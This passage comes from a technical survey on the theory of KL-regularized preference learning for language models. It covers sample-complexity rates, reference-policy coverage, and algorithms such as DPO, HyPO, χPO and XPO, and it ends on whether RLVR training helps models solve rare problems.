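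Rejection sampling from the reference model can take exponentially many draws even when a few ratings are enough to learn the reward. Suppose a response can have ten independent features, each present in 37% of reference responses and each adding 0.1 to the reward. Exact ratings of eleven suitably varied responses then determine the reward completely. A response with all ten features has reward 1, but only about one reference response in 22,000 has them all. At β = 0.02, the optimal policy returns such responses 89% of the time, so rejection sampling from π_ref needs about 19,600 draws for each response from π*, although it needs no further ratings. With twenty features, 21 ratings would be enough, but a response with all of them would appear about once in 490 million draws from π_ref.

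A learner that can only obtain complete responses by drawing them from π_ref cannot avoid this exponential factor by using the ratings better, because it cannot return a response it has never drawn. With ten features, a policy that never returns a response with all ten loses at least 0.044 at β = 0.02. To lose less, the learner has to draw such a response, which takes about 22,000 calls to π_ref on average. This is a limit on computation, and optimism does not remove it, because a high bonus on a response does not help until the learner can find that response.

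The limit depends on how the learner can use the model. If the ten features belong to ten successive sentences, the learner can check each sentence before drawing the next. Each sentence takes 2.7 tries on average, so a response with all ten features takes about 27 sentence draws. The learner could also lower β in stages and train the model to imitate the optimal policy at each stage. Five rounds at β = 0.1, each starting from the previous optimum, give the same final policy as one round at β = 0.02. The first round needs about 164 draws per accepted response, and later rounds need fewer because the features have become more common. This works only if the trained model reproduces each intermediate policy accurately, including its rare responses.

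Neither method helps find the single good response from the start of this section if it begins like any other response and partial success earns no reward. The learner then gets no signal until it has drawn the whole response.

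## Learning rates as the KL coefficient shrinks

In single-step problems, rewards again lie between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the regularized loss falls like 1/√n, as it would without a penalty, until it drops below roughly β. After that, it falls like 1/n. A smaller β therefore makes the slow phase longer, and a learner whose target loss is larger than β never reaches the fast phase. This switch can occur even in a problem with one prompt and two responses.

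### Two responses that are hard to tell apart

Suppose π_ref gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by Δ, but the learner does not know which response is better. In either case, the optimal policy returns the better response with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/β)). The learner has to choose one policy for both cases, and its regularized losses in the two cases always add up to at least

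2β ln cosh(Δ/(2β)),

where cosh v is the average of exp(v) and exp(−v). To see this, recall that each loss is β times a KL divergence from the optimal policy for that case. The sum of the two divergences is convex in the policy and doesn't change when the responses swap places, so it is smallest when the policy gives each response probability one half. Putting in that policy gives the formula.

For small v, ln cosh v is close to v²/2, and for large v it is close to v − ln 2. The smallest possible sum of the two losses is therefore about Δ²/(4β) when Δ is well below β, and about Δ − 1.39β when Δ is well above β. With no penalty, the losses always add up to exactly Δ.

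For Δ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.0025 at β = 1 and 0.086 at β = 0.01. At β = 1, each optimal policy returns its preferred response only 52.5% of the time, so an even split is close to both. That share rises to 99.995% at β = 0.01, where no single policy can be close to both.

To turn this into a learning rate, suppose the learner has n ratings of each response, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. A gap of Δ = 1/√n is then hard to detect, and even the best test picks the better response only 76% of the time. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected loss of any learner is at least

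0.48 · β ln cosh(1/(2β√n)).

| Ratings of each response | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0006 | 0.0058 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 0.000006 | 0.00006 | 0.00058 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000006 | 0.0000006 | 0.000006 | 0.000058 |

At β = 1, collecting 100 times as many ratings reduces this minimum loss by a factor of 100. At β = 0.001, the first hundredfold increase reduces it by a factor of 11 and the second by a factor of 36. The faster decrease begins when 1/√n is about β, where n is the number of ratings. This takes on the order of 100 ratings at β = 0.1 and a million at β = 0.001.

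The table follows worst-case bounds in assuming that the gap shrinks as n grows. For a fixed gap, a small β helps once n is large enough. With Δ = 0.1 and very many ratings, the expected loss of the Gibbs policy is about 0.25/n at β = 1 and 0.0045/n at β = 0.01. The optimal policy at β = 0.01 almost never returns the worse response, so small errors in the estimated rewards hardly change it. But the 0.0045/n rate holds only when n is well above 1/β², which is 10,000 at β = 0.01.

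### Many prompts

Zhao and colleagues prove the lower bound mentioned under two-stage sampling by repeating such a choice over M prompts. The better response to each prompt earns 1 with probability ½ + c, and the other does so with probability ½. Either response can be the better one, independently for each prompt, so the class contains N = 2^M candidate reward functions, and ln N is about 0.69M.

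Prompts arrive at random, so T ratings provide about T/M per prompt. The learner can't reliably find the better response until T/M is of order 1/c². Before that, its average loss is of order c²/β or c, whichever is smaller. For this to equal ε, c has to be the larger of √(βε) and ε. Substituting that value gives a sample count of order

ln N / (ε max(ε, β)),

which is the same as the smaller of ln N/(βε) and ln N/ε². Zhao and colleagues prove the same bound for comparisons. Coverage is not what makes this problem hard. If π_ref gives both responses equal probability, no density ratio can exceed 2.

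The paper's upper bound does not match the 1/ε² rate when β is below ε. Two-stage sampling needs on the order of D²/β² + 1/(βε) ratings, where D² is the coverage coefficient of the reward class. For D² = 10, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, that is about ten million ratings, while 1/ε² is 10,000.

### The two regimes for bandits

Ji and colleagues come close to matching upper and lower bounds at every β for a single prompt with K responses whose rewards are unrelated. They study the optimistic algorithm KL-UCB over T rounds. Up to logarithms of K and of the failure probability, its regret is of order

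(K/β) ln²T if β ≥ √(K/T), and √(KT ln T) if β ≤ √(K/T).

The second bound does not depend on β. At the boundary, a regret of √(KT) is an average loss of √(K/T) = β per round, so the switch again happens when the loss is about β.

In both bounds, the error in a response's estimated reward shrinks like 1/√i after i ratings. When the penalty is strong, the loss in a round is at most 1/β times the mean squared error under the current policy. The i-th rating of a response therefore contributes about 1/(βi), and summing over all ratings and responses gives (K/β) ln T. When the penalty is weak, the proof uses the error itself instead of its square, and the contributions of 1/√i add up to √(KT).

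The bound contains a second logarithm because it has to hold with high probability. The regret depends on each round's average error under the policy, but the learner samples only one response per round. The standard inequality for the differences between average and sampled errors allows their sum to reach order √T, which is too large for a logarithmic bound. Ji and colleagues instead show that the variance of the sum is at most of order K ln T when the errors are small. To do so, they divide the possible totals into ranges that double in size and apply a sharper inequality to each.

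The lower bound needs more than one hidden good response. When the penalty is strong and π_ref is uniform, every near-optimal policy returns each response with probability of about 1/K, so a mistake about one response adds only about Δ²/(βK) to the regret. Ji and colleagues therefore make half of the rewards uncertain. After t rounds, the learner still can't determine many of them to within √(K/t), and these mistakes together add about K/(βt) to the regret per round. The hardest gap changes with t, but the rewards in a single problem must stay fixed. Drawing the rewards from a continuous range solves this, because the same range contains hard gaps for every t.

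Adding K/(βt) over the rounds from t = K/β² to T gives a regret of order

(K/β) ln(β²T/K) when β ≥ √(K/T).

When β is fixed and T is huge, the logarithm is close to ln T, so the upper and lower bounds in the fast regime differ by about one factor of ln T. The logarithm falls to zero at the boundary. For β below the boundary, the lower bound is of order √(KT), apart from a factor of ln K close to the boundary. Logarithmic factors matter at realistic sizes. With K = 4 and T = 1,000,000, the boundary is at β = 0.002, but (K/β) ln²T drops below √(KT ln T) only when β is above about 0.1, ignoring constants.

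The sum starts at round K/β² because earlier rounds belong to the slow phase, so a learner with a fixed β goes through both phases in one run. Simulations by Ji and colleagues, with K = 4 and a million rounds, are consistent with this. They plot the largest regret over a range of gaps for β = 0.2, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, for which K/β² is 100, 1,600, 40,000 and 1,000,000. Regret grows like √t after the first 100 rounds when there is no penalty, but its growth slows over time when there is one, especially for larger β.

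### Decisions with several steps

A preprint by Liu gives the corresponding result for multi-step problems. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent's current state and action determine the probabilities of its next state. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less, with an effective horizon of H steps. The learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. It has access to a generative model, a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a next state drawn from those probabilities.

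Liu analyses the simplest method. It draws N next states for each of the K state-action pairs, estimates the transition probabilities by their frequencies and computes the regularized optimum for the estimated process. Up to logarithms, this policy is ε-optimal from every starting state after

KH³/(ε max(ε, β)) + KH

samples. No method can do better than the first term, even if it chooses each query after seeing earlier results, provided that ε is below min(H, H²/β) up to a constant factor. For K = 100, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the first term is a million samples at β = 1 and ten million at β = 0.1. It stays at ten million for every smaller β. The best earlier guarantee was the smaller of KH³/ε² and KH⁵/(βε), which is ten million in all these cases, so it showed no benefit from the penalty.

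The lower bound uses the log-cosh formula again. From a starting state, two actions lead to two states that give a reward of 1 per step until the process leaves them. The probabilities of staying in the two states differ by order δ. A stay lasts about H steps, so this changes the value of an action by about H²δ. The learner can't detect δ below about 1/√(HN), so a difference in value of about √(H³/N) can go undetected. Substituting this difference for Δ in the formula gives a loss of order √(H³/N) or H³/(βN), whichever is smaller.

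The upper bound starts from the loss identity, in which the loss equals β times the sum, along a trajectory, of the KL divergences between the learned and optimal policies. When the errors in the estimated action values are small compared with β, each divergence is at most of order 1/β² times the variance of those errors across actions. The largest squared error is of order H³/N. Assuming an error this large at each of the H steps would give a loss of order H⁴/(βN), which is too large by a factor of H.

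Liu removes the extra factor by analyzing the errors along a trajectory together. They all come from the same errors in the transition probabilities, and the error in an action's value already includes the effects of later steps. The total noise along a trajectory splits into uncorrelated parts, one for each random choice of action and one for each random transition. The variances of these parts add up to the total variance, which is of order H³/N. The variances across actions are only some of the terms in this sum, so their sum over the trajectory is also of order H³/N.

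Simulations of the two-action problem show both regimes. With H = 40 and four values of β, the worst loss over 13 gaps falls like 1/√N until N is about H³/β², and like 1/N afterwards. For N between 100 and 30 million, the loss stays within a factor of 3.6 of the smaller of √(H³/N) and H³/(βN). The simulations are useful evidence because the theorem's constants are so large that, with H = 40 and a 5% failure probability, the theorem applies only with at least about 11 million samples per pair.

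To measure the effect of H in the fast regime, Liu sets β = 1 and N = 256H³ and finds that the average simulated loss, multiplied by βN, grows like H^3.02. Liu attributes the cubic growth to repeated visits, since an error about one state counts again each time the process returns to it. In an exact calculation for very large N, replacing each repeated state with a chain of distinct states reduces the growth from H^3.07 to H^2.06. On randomly generated problems, the loss is several orders of magnitude below H³/(βN), so the worst case is a poor predictor of the loss on a typical problem.

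The polynomial rate depends on what the learner is trying to approximate. In the Bayesian reading, the optimal policy is a posterior distribution over responses. If chance also affects the outcome, an exact posterior over trajectories would change the probabilities of chance events as well as the policy, making lucky transitions more likely. Liu points out that learning this posterior can take a number of samples exponential in H/β. The regularized optimum changes only the policy, so it avoids this exponential sample requirement. In text generation, the exact posterior and the regularized optimum are the same, because no chance events follow the choice of a token.

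### Why choosing the queries removes the reference policy

Liu's upper bound does not depend on π_ref, even though π_ref may give some actions an arbitrarily small probability. The case of a single prompt with K responses shows why. Suppose the learner rates every response n times. Then, with high probability, every estimate is within e of the true reward, where e is of order √(ln K/n). The variance of the error is at most e² under any policy, so the quadratic formula limits the loss to e²/(2β). The older argument also limits it to 2e. Together, these bounds give a total of K/(ε max(ε, β)) ratings, up to logarithmic factors.

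In the earlier proofs, the factor exp(R/β) comes from converting an average error under π_ref into an average error under another policy. A learner that has rated every response equally often does not need this step. The optimal policy still depends on π_ref, but π_ref is known, so the learner needs no data about it.

If the learner samples only from π_ref, the number of samples it needs can keep growing as β falls below ε. Suppose one response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and π_ref gives the good response probability exp(−(1 − ε)/β). When β is well below ε, staying at π_ref loses about ε, and the learner needs exp((1 − ε)/β) draws on average to see the good response. For ε = 0.1, that is about 66 million draws at β = 0.05 and 10³⁹ at β = 0.01. In any one problem, the probability of a good response is fixed, which bounds the expected number of draws, but no single bound holds for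 all reference policies.

Choosing freely which responses to rate replaces the exponential factor with K, the number of possible responses, so it helps only when K is small. In principle, a developer can ask people to rate any text, but they can't rate all 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the developer would need some other way to decide which ones to rate. Liu's theorem also covers the case where the reward is known and the transitions are unknown, but when fine-tuning a language model, the transitions are known exactly and the reward is unknown.

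### From regularized loss to raw reward

All these fast rates are for the regularized loss. To see what they imply for raw reward, let p again be the best-response mass. The value J(π̂) of a learned policy is its expected reward minus a penalty, so the expected reward is at least J(π̂). The optimal value V is at most β ln(1/p) below the highest reward r_max, as the earlier discussion of raw reward showed. Hence

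r_max − E_π̂[r] ≤ regularized loss + β ln(1/p).

To guarantee a raw shortfall of at most ε, the learner can make each term at most ε/2, which means setting β to ε/(2 ln(1/p)). Unless π_ref returns a best response more than a third of the time, this β is smaller than the target loss of ε/2, so the problem is in the slow regime and the sample count is again of order 1/ε². In Liu's multi-step problems with a uniform reference policy, the same conversion brings the count back to KH³/ε².

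The table below assumes a best-response mass of 0.001 and a target regularized loss of 0.01. The rating counts are for a learner who can choose which responses to rate, and they omit constants and logarithms.

| β | Ratings per response | Guaranteed raw shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | none | no useful guarantee |
| 1 | 100 | no useful guarantee |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | at most 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | at most 0.079 |
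| 0.001 | 10,000 | at most 0.017 |

A more careful analysis could not restore the fast rate for raw reward in general, because the classical lower bound of order 1/ε² for unpenalized problems applies to every learner, including one that maximizes a penalized objective as an intermediate step. Some problems are easier, such as the running example, where the optimal policy at β = 0.087 is already within 0.01 of the highest reward. But the gap between good and bad responses is wide in that example, so a learner without a penalty would also need few ratings to tell them apart.

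The gap between regularized and ordinary regret can grow large over time. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularized regret might not have optimal ordinary regret. In the two-response problem with Δ = 0.1 and β = 1, the optimal policy has zero regularized regret, but it returns the worse response 47.5% of the time. It therefore loses an average of 0.0475 raw reward per round, or about 47,500 over a million rounds. An ordinary bandit algorithm would lose on the order of √(KT), or about 1,400, over the same million rounds.

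### An easier problem or a different one

One can read the fast rate as a sign that regularization makes learning easier, since the penalty makes the loss from a small error quadratic in the error, or as a sign that it replaces the original problem with a less demanding one. Very large β supports the second reading. At β = 12.5, as shown earlier, π_ref is already within 0.01 of the regularized optimum and the learner needs no data, yet in the running example π_ref still gives a good response only once in a thousand attempts.

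Liu's bound of H³/(8β) on the loss of π_ref plays the same role in multi-step problems, and it explains why the lower bound on samples can't hold for every ε. When β is above H, Liu leaves open how many samples are needed for some values of ε. For H = 100 and β = 10,000, the lower bound applies only up to an ε of about 1, ignoring constants, while π_ref is guaranteed to be good enough only when ε is at least 12.5.

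The first reading is reasonable if staying close to π_ref is part of the goal. A developer might want to keep the reference model's fluency and variety even if the reward were known exactly. The regularized optimum is then the policy the developer wants. β stays fixed as data accumulate, and the 1/n rate measures progress towards that policy. In another simulation by Ji and colleagues, with five responses and random rewards, the learned policy at β = 0.5 approaches the regularized optimum and stays close to π_ref. At β = 0.02, it moves towards always returning the best response.

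If the developer uses the KL penalty only because the reward estimate is unreliable, they have a reason to lower β as the estimate improves. The estimation error shrinks like 1/√n. If β shrinks at the same rate or faster, the loss never enters the fast phase. The raw-reward guarantee for SE-POPO, described earlier, follows this pattern.

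## Coverage of policies that are trained in practice

The bound exp(R/β) applies to exact Gibbs policies of rewards with range R, but a trained language model need not be such a policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training on comparisons, can move probability to responses that π_ref almost never gives, because its loss does not limit the reward that the trained policy implies. In one set of summarization experiments, the average density ratio was at least 6 · 10¹¹ for every trained model. Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can only reinforce answers that the model produces during training.

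### The reward that DPO implies

By the formula in the second section, the reward of a response is β ln[π*(a)/π_ref(a)] plus the soft value V, which cancels in Bradley-Terry comparisons. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model. It treats

r_π(a) = β ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)]

as the reward implied by a policy π, and looks for the policy under which the observed choices are most probable. If people preferred a to b, that pair contributes ln σ(r_π(a) − r_π(b)) to the objective, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

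Rearranging the definition of the implied reward r_π gives π = π_ref exp(r_π/β). Every policy with the same support as π_ref is therefore the Gibbs policy of its own implied reward, and the density-ratio bound is informative only if that reward has a limited range. For example, if a policy makes a response 10¹⁸ times as likely as π_ref does, the implied reward of that response is 4.1 at β = 0.1.

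If the developer considers only policies whose implied rewards have range at most R, DPO is equivalent to fitting a reward by maximum likelihood and taking its Gibbs policy, so the earlier guarantees apply. But a neural network has no such limit built in, and the data may not impose one. Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 1, so the better one wins 73% of the time, but the dataset compares them only once. The objective then keeps increasing however wide the implied gap becomes.

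DPO also never samples from the policy it trains. The reverse KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so estimating it requires such samples. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the dataset.

### Probability on responses outside the data

Song and colleagues give a failure case with three responses, of which π_ref produces only the first two. Suppose the implied reward is too low by a small amount e on both. The policy then gives each of them exp(−e/β) times its probability under π*, and gives the third response the remaining 1 − exp(−e/β). With e = 0.01, that remainder is 9.5% at β = 0.1 and 63% at β = 0.01. The KL divergence from π_ref is infinite, so the objective J is minus infinity, even though the implied reward is accurate to within 0.01 on all the data.

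This error does not affect the DPO loss, because an error shared by both responses cancels in every comparison. A policy that gives the first two responses a combined probability of one in a million has the same DPO loss as π*, provided the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under π*.

Some theoretical work avoids infinite divergences by defining the DPO loss as infinite for any policy that puts probability outside the support of π_ref. This doesn't help much with language models, because they give every string a positive probability. If the third response has reference probability 10⁻²⁰ and the policy gives it 9.5%, its density ratio is about 10¹⁹, whereas the ratio for a Gibbs policy with R = 1 and β = 0.1 is at most 22,026. The regularized loss is now finite, but it is still about 0.4 if the third response's reward equals the soft value.

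Moving probability to unseen responses can also be correct. Researchers have observed that DPO often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its data, so other responses must gain. Song and colleagues prove that this can be correct when the reward is linear in known features. For example, suppose three responses have rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, and the second response's features are halfway between those of the other two. If the data compare only the first two responses, those comparisons still determine the reward of the third. If π_ref gives the third response 1% and splits the rest equally, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 returns the third response 75% of the time and lowers the probabilities of the other two. The benefit of the shift depends on whether the features predict the reward of unseen responses.

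### Global coverage, KL-ball coverage and HyPO

Song and colleagues prove that DPO has a performance guarantee if π_ref covers all policies. The loss in performance is then at most of order C√ε, where C is the global coverage coefficient and ε is the mean squared error of the implied reward on reference data. They also prove that without global coverage, an implied reward that is accurate on reference data does not guarantee good performance. Global coverage is unrealistic for text, since C was at least about 10⁴⁷⁰ in the earlier example with 100 tokens.

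Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model and then maximizes the penalized objective using samples from the policy. Developers usually clip or normalize the reward model's output so that it stays within some range R. The KL divergence of the resulting policy from π_ref is then at most R/β, so π_ref only has to cover policies whose KL divergence from it is within this bound.

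Song and colleagues say it is unclear whether RLHF needs even this weaker condition. RLHF does not need it when optimizing exactly over all policies, because exp(R/β) can replace the KL-ball coefficient, as in the earlier fast-rate argument. In practice, RLHF training stops after a limited number of noisy updates, and its final policy may break the bound too. But the training at least measures the divergence on the policy's own samples, so the penalty rises as soon as the policy starts to produce unseen responses.

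Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds this check to DPO. At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of comparisons, samples responses from the current policy, and uses them to estimate the gradient of λ KL(π‖π_ref). The sampled responses need no labels, and the method needs neither a reward model nor the value network that many reinforcement learning algorithms train. The developer must choose the coefficient λ as well as β.

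Song and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge. HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. It also lowered the KL divergence from π_ref by 40% and 29%, respectively. The improvement for the smaller model is less certain, since the standard deviation over three runs was about 2.5 percentage points for each method. HyPO's win rate remained below published results for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

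A second experiment used DPO and HyPO to train the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted score was 26.0 for the original model, 28.4 after DPO and 30.7 after HyPO. On MT-Bench, another test of conversation, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

HyPO controls an average, so it does not restore the density-ratio bound or rule out policies like the odd-response policy in the first section.

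### χPO and the case against KL regularization

Overoptimization occurs when training continues to raise the learned reward while true quality falls. Huang and colleagues argue that this happens because existing algorithms use the information in the data badly, rather than because the data contain too little information to prevent it. They also argue that the KL penalty does not prevent overoptimization.

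The example has one prompt, four responses and n comparisons of pairs drawn from π_ref, with n set to 1,000 here. One response is safe, with reward 0.5 and reference probability 0.5. Two are rare, with reference probability 1/2,000 each. One of the rare responses has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the developer doesn't know which is which. The fourth response is common and has reward 0.

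There is a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both candidate rewards then fit equally well, and the developer may end up with the wrong one. At β = 0.05, the Gibbs policy of the wrong reward returns the bad rare response 96% of the time. The probability of the safe response falls from 50% to 4%, even though half the data were about it. As in the linear example, DPO lowers the probability of every response in the data, but this time the extrapolation is wrong.

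This example rules out small values of β for DPO, but not all values. With β = 1/ln n, or 0.145, the policy returns the safe response 94% of the time and earns only 0.03 less than a policy that always returns it. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to extend the failure to every β.

Their alternative, χPO, makes a small change to DPO. Where DPO has the logarithm of the density ratio w, χPO has

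w + ln w,

and it clips each difference in implied reward to lie between −2R and 2R. This loss corresponds to the combined KL and chi-squared penalty described earlier, under which the largest density ratio grows only like R/β. At β = 0.1, raising a response's implied reward by 1 from its value at w = 1 requires a density ratio of 22,026 under DPO but only about 8.8 under χPO. In the example with the wrong reward, χPO at β = 0.05 returns the bad response 0.5% of the time and earns 0.003 less than the safe response.

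The guarantee for χPO compares its raw reward with that of any policy π that the developer might have wanted. Leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the reward range, the shortfall is at most of order

√(C_π/n) + βC_π + 1/(βn),

where C_π is the average density ratio of π, the quantity 1 + χ² from the first section. With the best β, the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε is of order C_π/ε². In the running example, the policy that returns only good responses has C_π = 1,000, so a shortfall of 0.1 takes on the order of 100,000 comparisons. The best β depends on C_π, which the developer doesn't know. A β of order 1/√n works for every π at once, but the shortfall is then of order C_π/√n.

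The last term in the guarantee shows how the chi-squared penalty limits how much the learner can gain by exploiting reward errors. Let e be the root-mean-square reward error on reference data. Moving to a policy with divergence χ² can make the estimated reward too high by about e√χ², but the penalty subtracts (β/2)χ², so the error minus the penalty is never more than e²/(2β). A KL penalty gives no such limit, because √χ² can be exponentially large even when the KL divergence is small.

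Huang and colleagues also compare the policy classes that the two penalties require. β must shrink as n grows for the learned policy to compete with good policies in raw reward. With n = 10,000 and R = 1, setting β = 1/√n = 0.01 gives a density-ratio limit of order 100 for χPO. For DPO, the class has to allow ratios up to about exp(100), or 2.7 · 10⁴³, so a guarantee based on the largest ratio in the class is useless. The fast rates for KL regularization are consistent with this because they apply when β is fixed and the objective includes the penalty.

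The experiments use TL;DR summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

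At their best settings, χPO and DPO perform about equally, given standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points respectively. A poor choice of β or too much training harms χPO less than DPO. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the two at the same β, where χPO has the stronger penalty and stays closer to π_ref.

DPO declines with further training at β = 0.05. This is also evidence that its policies are not at a fixed regularized optimum, because the optimum for a given reward and β does not depend on the number of passes over the data. DPO may decline because it keeps widening the implied reward gaps on pairs it has already fitted.

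Even pessimistic algorithms can fail when preferences do not come from a reward. Huang and colleagues construct two general preference models for which π_ref covers an unregularized equilibrium with a probability ratio of at most 2, yet no algorithm can find a good policy for both, however many comparisons it has. A fixed β avoids this problem because π_ref then covers every possible equilibrium to within a factor of exp(1/β), but that factor grows without limit as β approaches zero.

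### Assuming that log-ratios are bounded

Theorists can restore the density-ratio bound for DPO-like methods by assuming it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, assume that every policy in the class satisfies

|ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)]| ≤ V_max/β

for every response. This says that the implied reward lies between −V_max and V_max. Gibbs policies of rewards with range R satisfy it with V_max = R. Xie and colleagues say that developers can measure and control V_max in practice. Song and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that no natural class of policies has this property. They consider the idea of first removing policies that stray too far and conclude that it is impossible in practice.

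The sceptical view is more convincing for neural networks. A developer can measure the log-ratio on sampled responses, but the assumption covers every string, including those neither model is likely to produce. Clipping inside the loss, as in χPO, removes the incentive to widen a gap beyond the limit for pairs in the dataset, but it does not constrain the policy's probabilities on other responses.

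XPO, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, does not rely on the assumption for its coverage. In each round, it compares a response from the current policy with one from π_ref. It then minimizes the DPO loss plus a small multiple of the log-probabilities that the new policy assigns to the reference responses collected so far. Lowering those probabilities leaves more probability for other responses, which acts as a form of optimism.

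The regularized loss after T rounds is of order √(C_cov/T), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on V_max and the reward range. C_cov is the largest density ratio of any policy in the class to the single distribution that covers the class best. Because π_ref is one candidate for that distribution, the assumption implies C_cov is at most exp(V_max/β). C_cov can be far smaller than this bound. For example, with only two responses, C_cov is at most 2, because the uniform distribution covers every policy with a ratio of at most 2.

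Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO, which samples both responses from the current policy and adds no bonus, can fail even when only two responses are possible. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy from the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds has a regularized loss of at least 1/8. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. The reference policy gives the better response so little probability that the learner is unlikely to try it, as in the earlier example with one rare good response. XPO's guarantee has no explicit exponential in 1/β, but it gives only the slow rate, and its optimization problem gets harder as β shrinks.

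### When a small loss guarantees coverage

So far, the question has been whether π_ref covers a policy. One can also ask whether a trained policy π covers the regularized optimum π*, which would make its samples useful for further learning. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove that it does if its regularized loss is small enough. If the log-ratio between π and π_ref never exceeds R/β in either direction, then

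E_π*[π*/π] ≤ 1 + κ · [J(π*) − J(π)]/β,

where κ = (x − 1)²/(x − 1 − ln x) and x = exp(2R/β).

The inequality follows from the loss identity in the second section. Let w = π*/π. The loss divided by β is KL(π‖π*), which equals the average of w − 1 − ln w under π, because w averages 1. The left-hand side equals 1 plus the average of (w − 1)² under π. The ratio of (w − 1)² to w − 1 − ln w increases with w, and w is at most exp(2R/β), so the ratio is at most κ.

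Any such result requires a penalty. Without one, if one response has reward 1 and another has reward 0.999, a policy that always returns the second loses only 0.001 but never samples the first. With a penalty, the result holds at every β, but κ grows like exp(2R/β). The table shows how small the loss must be to guarantee an average ratio of at most 2 when R = 1.

| β | κ | Required loss |
|---|---|---|
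| 1 | 9.3 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 0.0086 |
| 0.2 | 22,035 | 0.000009 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 · 10⁸ | 2 · 10⁻¹⁰ |

The exponential factor reflects a real gap in coverage, not just a weakness of the proof. In the running example at β = 0.1, suppose a policy keeps half of the good responses and reduces the others to the lowest probability that the assumption allows. Its regularized loss is only about 0.07, but the good responses it reduced are 21 million times as likely under π* as under this policy. The average ratio is about 10 million. A policy can therefore score well on the objective and still be a poor source of data about many good responses.

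Huang, Li and colleagues use the result to choose policies for collecting data. If several existing reward models are available, their algorithm favours the Gibbs policies with the highest estimated objective values, since a high value implies good coverage. It also includes a policy trained on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, the regret grows as √T, with no factor for the number of responses or the complexity of the policy class. If the average loss falls as 1/√T, the bound on the average ratio reaches 2 after about (κ/β)² rounds, ignoring constants, which is 86 rounds at β = 1 and about 2 · 10¹⁹ at β = 0.1.

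### Measured divergences and the ratios they imply

Huang and colleagues describe β = 0.05 with one pass over the data as standard for DPO on TL;DR summaries. With R = 1, exp(R/β) is 4.9 · 10⁸ at this β and 7 · 10⁸⁶ at their smaller value of 0.005. A training method with no KL term corresponds to β = 0, where the formula gives no finite bound.

These figures depend heavily on the reward scale. If R is 3, which means the best response beats the worst 95% of the time instead of 73%, exp(R/β) at β = 0.05 rises to about 10²⁶.

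The KL divergences that Song and colleagues measured can be used as a check without knowing R. KL is the average log-ratio, so the largest ratio is at least exp(KL). By Jensen's inequality, the average ratio, 1 + χ², is also at least exp(KL). For a Gibbs policy, KL is at most R/β, so R must be at least β times KL. The last column of the table gives this lower bound on R for β = 0.05.

| Trained model | KL from π_ref | Average ratio is at least | Smallest possible R at β = 0.05 |
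|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1.4 billion parameters | 44.9 | 3 · 10¹⁹ | 2.2 |
| HyPO, 1.4 billion | 27.1 | 6 · 10¹¹ | 1.4 |
| DPO, 2.8 billion | 69.0 | 9 · 10²⁹ | 3.4 |
| HyPO, 2.8 billion | 49.0 | 2 · 10²¹ | 2.4 |

A Gibbs policy with R = 1 at this β has a KL divergence of at most 20, so none of these models could be one. The reward ranges they would need are still plausible for human preferences, so the measurements do not show that the implied rewards are unreasonable. The measurements also do not give an upper limit on any ratio.

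Modest changes in the probability of each token multiply into very large probability ratios for whole responses. The summaries had at most 53 tokens. If a divergence of 69 is spread evenly over 53 tokens, each token is about 3.7 times as likely under the trained model as under π_ref. For a divergence of 27, the factor is about 1.7.

When density ratios are this large, they cannot usefully guarantee that a reward model accurate on reference samples is also accurate on the policy's samples. Yet HyPO's larger model won half of its comparisons, probably because what a reward model learns from reference summaries also applies to new ones. This is coverage of a reward class in the sense of D².

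### Whether reinforcement learning finds rare answers

The clearest practical test of coverage is whether training helps a model solve problems that its base model almost never solves. Researchers study this in models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer. They measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

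*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares trained models with their base models across several model families, algorithms, and benchmarks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solve more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, is small (for example, k = 1), but the base models solve more when k is large. The paper concludes that the reasoning abilities of RLVR models come from their base models and do not extend beyond them.

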